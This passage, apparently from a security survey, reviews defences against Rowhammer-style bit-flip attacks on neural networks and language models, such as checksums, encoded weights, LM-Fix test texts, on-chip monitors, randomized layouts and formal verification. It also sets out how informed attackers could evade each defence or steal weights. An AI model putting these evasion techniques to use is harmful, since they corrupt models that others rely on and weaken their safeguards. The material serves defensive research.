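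RADAR, an early defence of this kind, stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights. Velčický and colleagues report that it detects 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18, using less than 1% extra computation and 5.6 KB of memory. They add that an attacker can defeat RADAR with one more fault by also flipping the checksum. They report that HASHTAG, which uses hashes, detects 100% of attacks with 0.01% extra computation and 1.8 KB of memory.

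HASHTAG has such low overhead partly because it checks only the layers that a gradient search would attack. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* argues, but does not test, that CoarseHammer would therefore escape both defences by flipping bits in the biases and other high-precision values, which the defences leave out. But a checksum could easily cover these values with almost no added overhead, because they take up so little memory.

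Velčický and colleagues' own defence, DeepNcode, makes weights harder to change by storing each 4-bit weight as a pattern of 7 to 9 bits, which a program decodes before the network uses the weight. In the 7-bit version, any two valid patterns differ in at least three bits. Flipping the top bit of an unencoded weight can turn 5 into −3, but in this code the same change takes seven flips, from 0101110 to 1010001. The researchers chose these patterns after simulating 7,500 attacks, in which 71% of the changes to 4-bit weights and 80% of those to 8-bit weights affected the top bit.

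With 12-bit patterns for 8-bit weights, the average number of flips needed to ruin the image classifier ResNet-20 rose from 19 to about 223. The researchers calculated this figure by taking the weight changes from attacks on the unprotected network and counting the flips each would need in the code; they did not run new attacks. An attacker who knew the code could choose changes that need fewer flips. For example, turning 5 into −8, stored as 1111111, takes only three flips and changes the weight by 13 instead of 8. The code therefore guarantees three or four flips for each changed weight, depending on the version, rather than seven or twelve.

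How often a device should check its weights depends on how fast an attacker can flip bits. Velčický and colleagues estimate that about 36 flips would take 11 seconds at 0.31 flips per second, but they multiplied the two numbers instead of dividing 36 by 0.31, which gives nearly two minutes. The rate comes from RAMBleed, where it was the speed at which an attacker could read a key, so it is a poor guide to how fast an attacker can change weights.

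### Checking what the network computes

Another approach limits the values that pass between layers. Ranger records the largest value that each activation layer produces on a fifth of the training data, and cuts any larger value down to that limit. This can protect a floating-point network when one bit flip turns an output of 0.1 into 10^38.

Ranger did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six convolutional networks tested. A network with 8-bit values already has a limit in each layer, and Ranger's limits matched the existing ones in 91% of the activation layers. A flipped bias pushes its channel to that limit, and capping the channel leaves it there. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but it stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five networks.

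DeepDyve runs a second, smaller network alongside the main one and repeats the main computation whenever their outputs differ. In the CoarseHammer tests, the second network was half the size of the first, and DeepDyve raised false alarms on 9% of inputs in normal use. After 20 bit flips in each network, it flagged more than 96% of inputs. Repeating the computation didn't help, because the main network still had the same wrong weights. DeepDyve is designed for transient faults and assumes that the second network is intact. Still, such a large rise in alarms clearly signals that the weights should be reloaded.

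*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a language model for faults by giving it a fixed text, letting it produce one token, and comparing the numbers in its last layer with a stored reference. Any difference counts as an error, so the server must do the calculation in the same way each time, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

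The researchers flipped single random bits in ten models, 500,000 times in each. With a test text of 200 tokens, they detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips, depending on the model. The abstract's figure of more than 94% holds for only five of the ten models at this length. With 1,000 tokens, detection rose to at least 96.8%, but running time increased by as much as 28.9%. The undetected flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. Missing a flip therefore matters less in these models than in a cipher, although the researchers tested only random flips.

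LM-Fix can also repair weights without reloading the model. Suppose a neuron has the weights 50 and −25, and the reference inputs are 1 and 2. The correct result is 50 × 1 − 25 × 2 = 0. If a bit flip turns −25 into 103, the result becomes 256. Dividing the difference of 256 by the input 2 shows that the weight rose by 128, so the old value was 103 − 128 = −25. SNIFF uses the same kind of subtraction to steal a weight.

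With more reference inputs, LM-Fix can solve for up to 50 wrong weights in each layer, using extra data that take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that this repair is over 100 times faster than reloading the model. However, it does not fix the weak memory cells, so an attacker can keep hammering them.

They also argue that occasional checks are enough, because finding a useful bit flip in GPU memory took about 30 hours per memory bank. GPUThor has since made such attacks far faster, so the interval between checks needs rethinking.

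Monitors built into the chip don't need a special test, because they observe the network during normal use. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) added counters that record statistics for each layer, such as the share of neurons that output zero. A small classifier on the chip uses these statistics to decide whether the weights have changed. It was up to 98% accurate for image networks and 74% to 95% accurate for language models. Unlike a checksum, the classifier can raise an alarm when the weights are intact. If 2% of healthy runs triggered an alarm, a camera that analysed ten images a second would raise one every five seconds on average, so an operator would have to wait for several alarms before acting.

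BARE-AI's repair is deliberately rough. It looks for weights that are unusually far from their layer's average, measured by

z = (weight − average) / standard deviation,

and moves them back towards the normal range. If the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the flipped weight of 1.03 has a z of 3.4 and stands out, while the original −0.25 would not. This restored nearly normal accuracy in image networks but only part of it in language models. The rule can't identify every wrong weight. A floating-point weight whose sign bit has flipped is still as far from an average of zero as before.

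### Hiding the bits that matter

A defender can also make it harder for an attacker to hit the right bit. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) inserts dummy neurons and layers into a network each time the network loads. A dummy neuron has only zero weights, so it doesn't change the output, but it shifts the positions of the weights stored after it. An attacker who has worked out which bits to flip in the original network then flips other bits instead, which is usually harmless.

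The same idea protects software. Yan and colleagues move the vulnerable branches by inserting instructions that do nothing into the mathematical library the network uses. Few branches are vulnerable. When the researchers reversed 154,554 branches one at a time, 85 reversals lowered the network's accuracy and 148 caused crashes or timeouts.

Yan and colleagues compare the random layout to a cryptographic key, because only the layout, not the method, has to stay secret. They suggest choosing a new layout about every ten minutes, much as some cryptographic devices change keys between runs. But the layout is harder to keep secret than a key in a security chip, because anyone who can read the memory can see it.

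The defence also assumes that random flips do little harm, which is not true of flips in high-precision values. The CoarseHammer paper therefore expects its attack to defeat the defence, but doesn't test this. The outcome is uncertain because the attack uses the order in which the network loads to predict where the target values will end up, and random dummy layers could disrupt that order.

### Proofs for a limited number of flips

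A proof can rule out all attacks within stated limits, including those that testing against known attacks could miss. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a limit on the attacker, who can change any m parameters by flipping at most n bits in each. The program tries to prove that no attack within this limit can change the network's classification of those inputs.

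The program first replaces an attacked parameter with the range of values it could take. In the toy neuron, flipping one bit of the second weight can turn −25 into any of eight other values, from −89 to 103. With the scale factor of 0.01 and inputs of 1 and 2, the neuron's output then lies between 0 and 2.66. If the final answer changes only when this output exceeds 3, no single flip in that weight can change the answer. A range can include values that no flip produces, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. When the proof fails, the program solves an exact but slower optimization problem.

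Zhang and colleagues applied the method to networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and up to four flipped bits in a parameter. By default, they assume the attacker can change only one parameter. They justify this by saying that DeepHammer typically causes only a single flip, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 to 24 flips that DeepHammer used on real computers. Allowing changes to more parameters quickly becomes difficult because there are so many combinations. A network with 100,000 weights has about five billion pairs of weights and about 8 × 10^22 sets of five.

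### Attackers who know the defence

By Kerckhoffs's principle, a countermeasure should work even against an attacker who knows about it. Tests of network defences often don't include such an attacker, as the last column shows.

| Defence | Attacks tested | Result | Cost | Did the attacker know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded weights (DeepNcode) | Three bit-flip attacks on image classifiers | About 7 times as many flips for 4-bit weights, 11 to 12 times for 8-bit | 50% to 125% more memory; decoding takes about 37% as long as one run | No |
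| Range limits (Ranger) | CoarseHammer | No protection | Not measured | No, and it didn't need to |
| Second network (DeepDyve) | CoarseHammer | Over 96% of inputs flagged, answers not restored | About 9% more computation in earlier tests | Yes, it attacked both networks |
| Random layout (ObfusBFA) | Six attacks on weights and code | Accuracy within 3 points of normal; targeted attacks succeeded at most 21.4% of the time | 6.6% more time on ResNet-20 | In some tests, but not the layout |
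| Fixed test text (LM-Fix) | Random flips; two attacks that weaken refusals | At least 91.1% of single flips and all of the chosen attacks detected | 1% to 7.7% more time | No |
| On-chip monitors (BARE-AI) | Random, targeted and adaptive flips | Up to 98% accuracy for image networks, 74% to 95% for language models | Under 4% more chip area, under 3% more energy, about 10% more time | In some tests |
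| Formal verification | Every attack within the limit | A proof, or a list of vulnerable parameters | Computation before deployment | Makes no difference |

The adaptive attacker in ObfusBFA knew that the weights had moved but not how far, so it flipped a range of bits around each original position. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 75.1%. Yan and colleagues call this no significant drop, which understates the loss, but the network remained usable. The most successful targeted attack of this kind worked 22.9% of the time.

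A well-informed attacker could be a bigger problem for LM-Fix. Someone who has the weights and knows the test text can try bit flips on a private copy until they find one that does harm without changing the test result. Mixture-of-experts models look particularly exposed, because a flip in an expert that the test text never activates has no effect on the test. Tahmasivand and colleagues tested ten models, none of them of this type. An operator could treat the test text like a cryptographic key, keeping it secret and changing it often.

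### Repairing a weight does not undo a leak

Detecting faults in a cipher mainly protects confidentiality, because a device that withholds faulty outputs denies the attacker the data needed to find the key. The network defences above mainly protect integrity. They do little against attacks that steal weights, and some could make those attacks easier.

DeepSteal and GPUBreach, for example, read the weights without changing them, so checksums, monitors and test texts have nothing to detect.

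An alarm can also reveal a secret bit. In the safe-error attack on weights, the attacker can't always tell whether forcing a bit to 1 changed it, because the network may tolerate the error. But if the chip checks each weight as it reads it and stops when it finds an error, it stops if the bit was 0 and continues if it was 1, which reveals the bit to the attacker. Silent correction avoids this leak, provided it takes no longer than a normal read. RAMBleed exploited the delay that correction causes in ECC memory.

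Encoding has a similar drawback, because it can help an attacker who reads memory through Rowhammer to correct misread bits. The attacker cannot find these errors in ordinary weights, but with a code like DeepNcode's, reading six of a pattern's seven bits correctly is enough to work out the seventh. The data that LM-Fix stores for repairs also reveal information about the weights and need the same protection as the weights.

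To prevent theft, a defender has to stop the attacker from reading the weights. Encrypting memory does this if each customer has a separate key. A defender can also keep different programs' data physically apart in memory, so that hammering in one program's area can't affect or reveal another's. CoarseHammer cites Citadel, a system that does this and uses an average of 7.2% more memory. It would also stop Rowhammer attacks on integrity. Reloading the original weights keeps the owner's answers correct but doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen copy.
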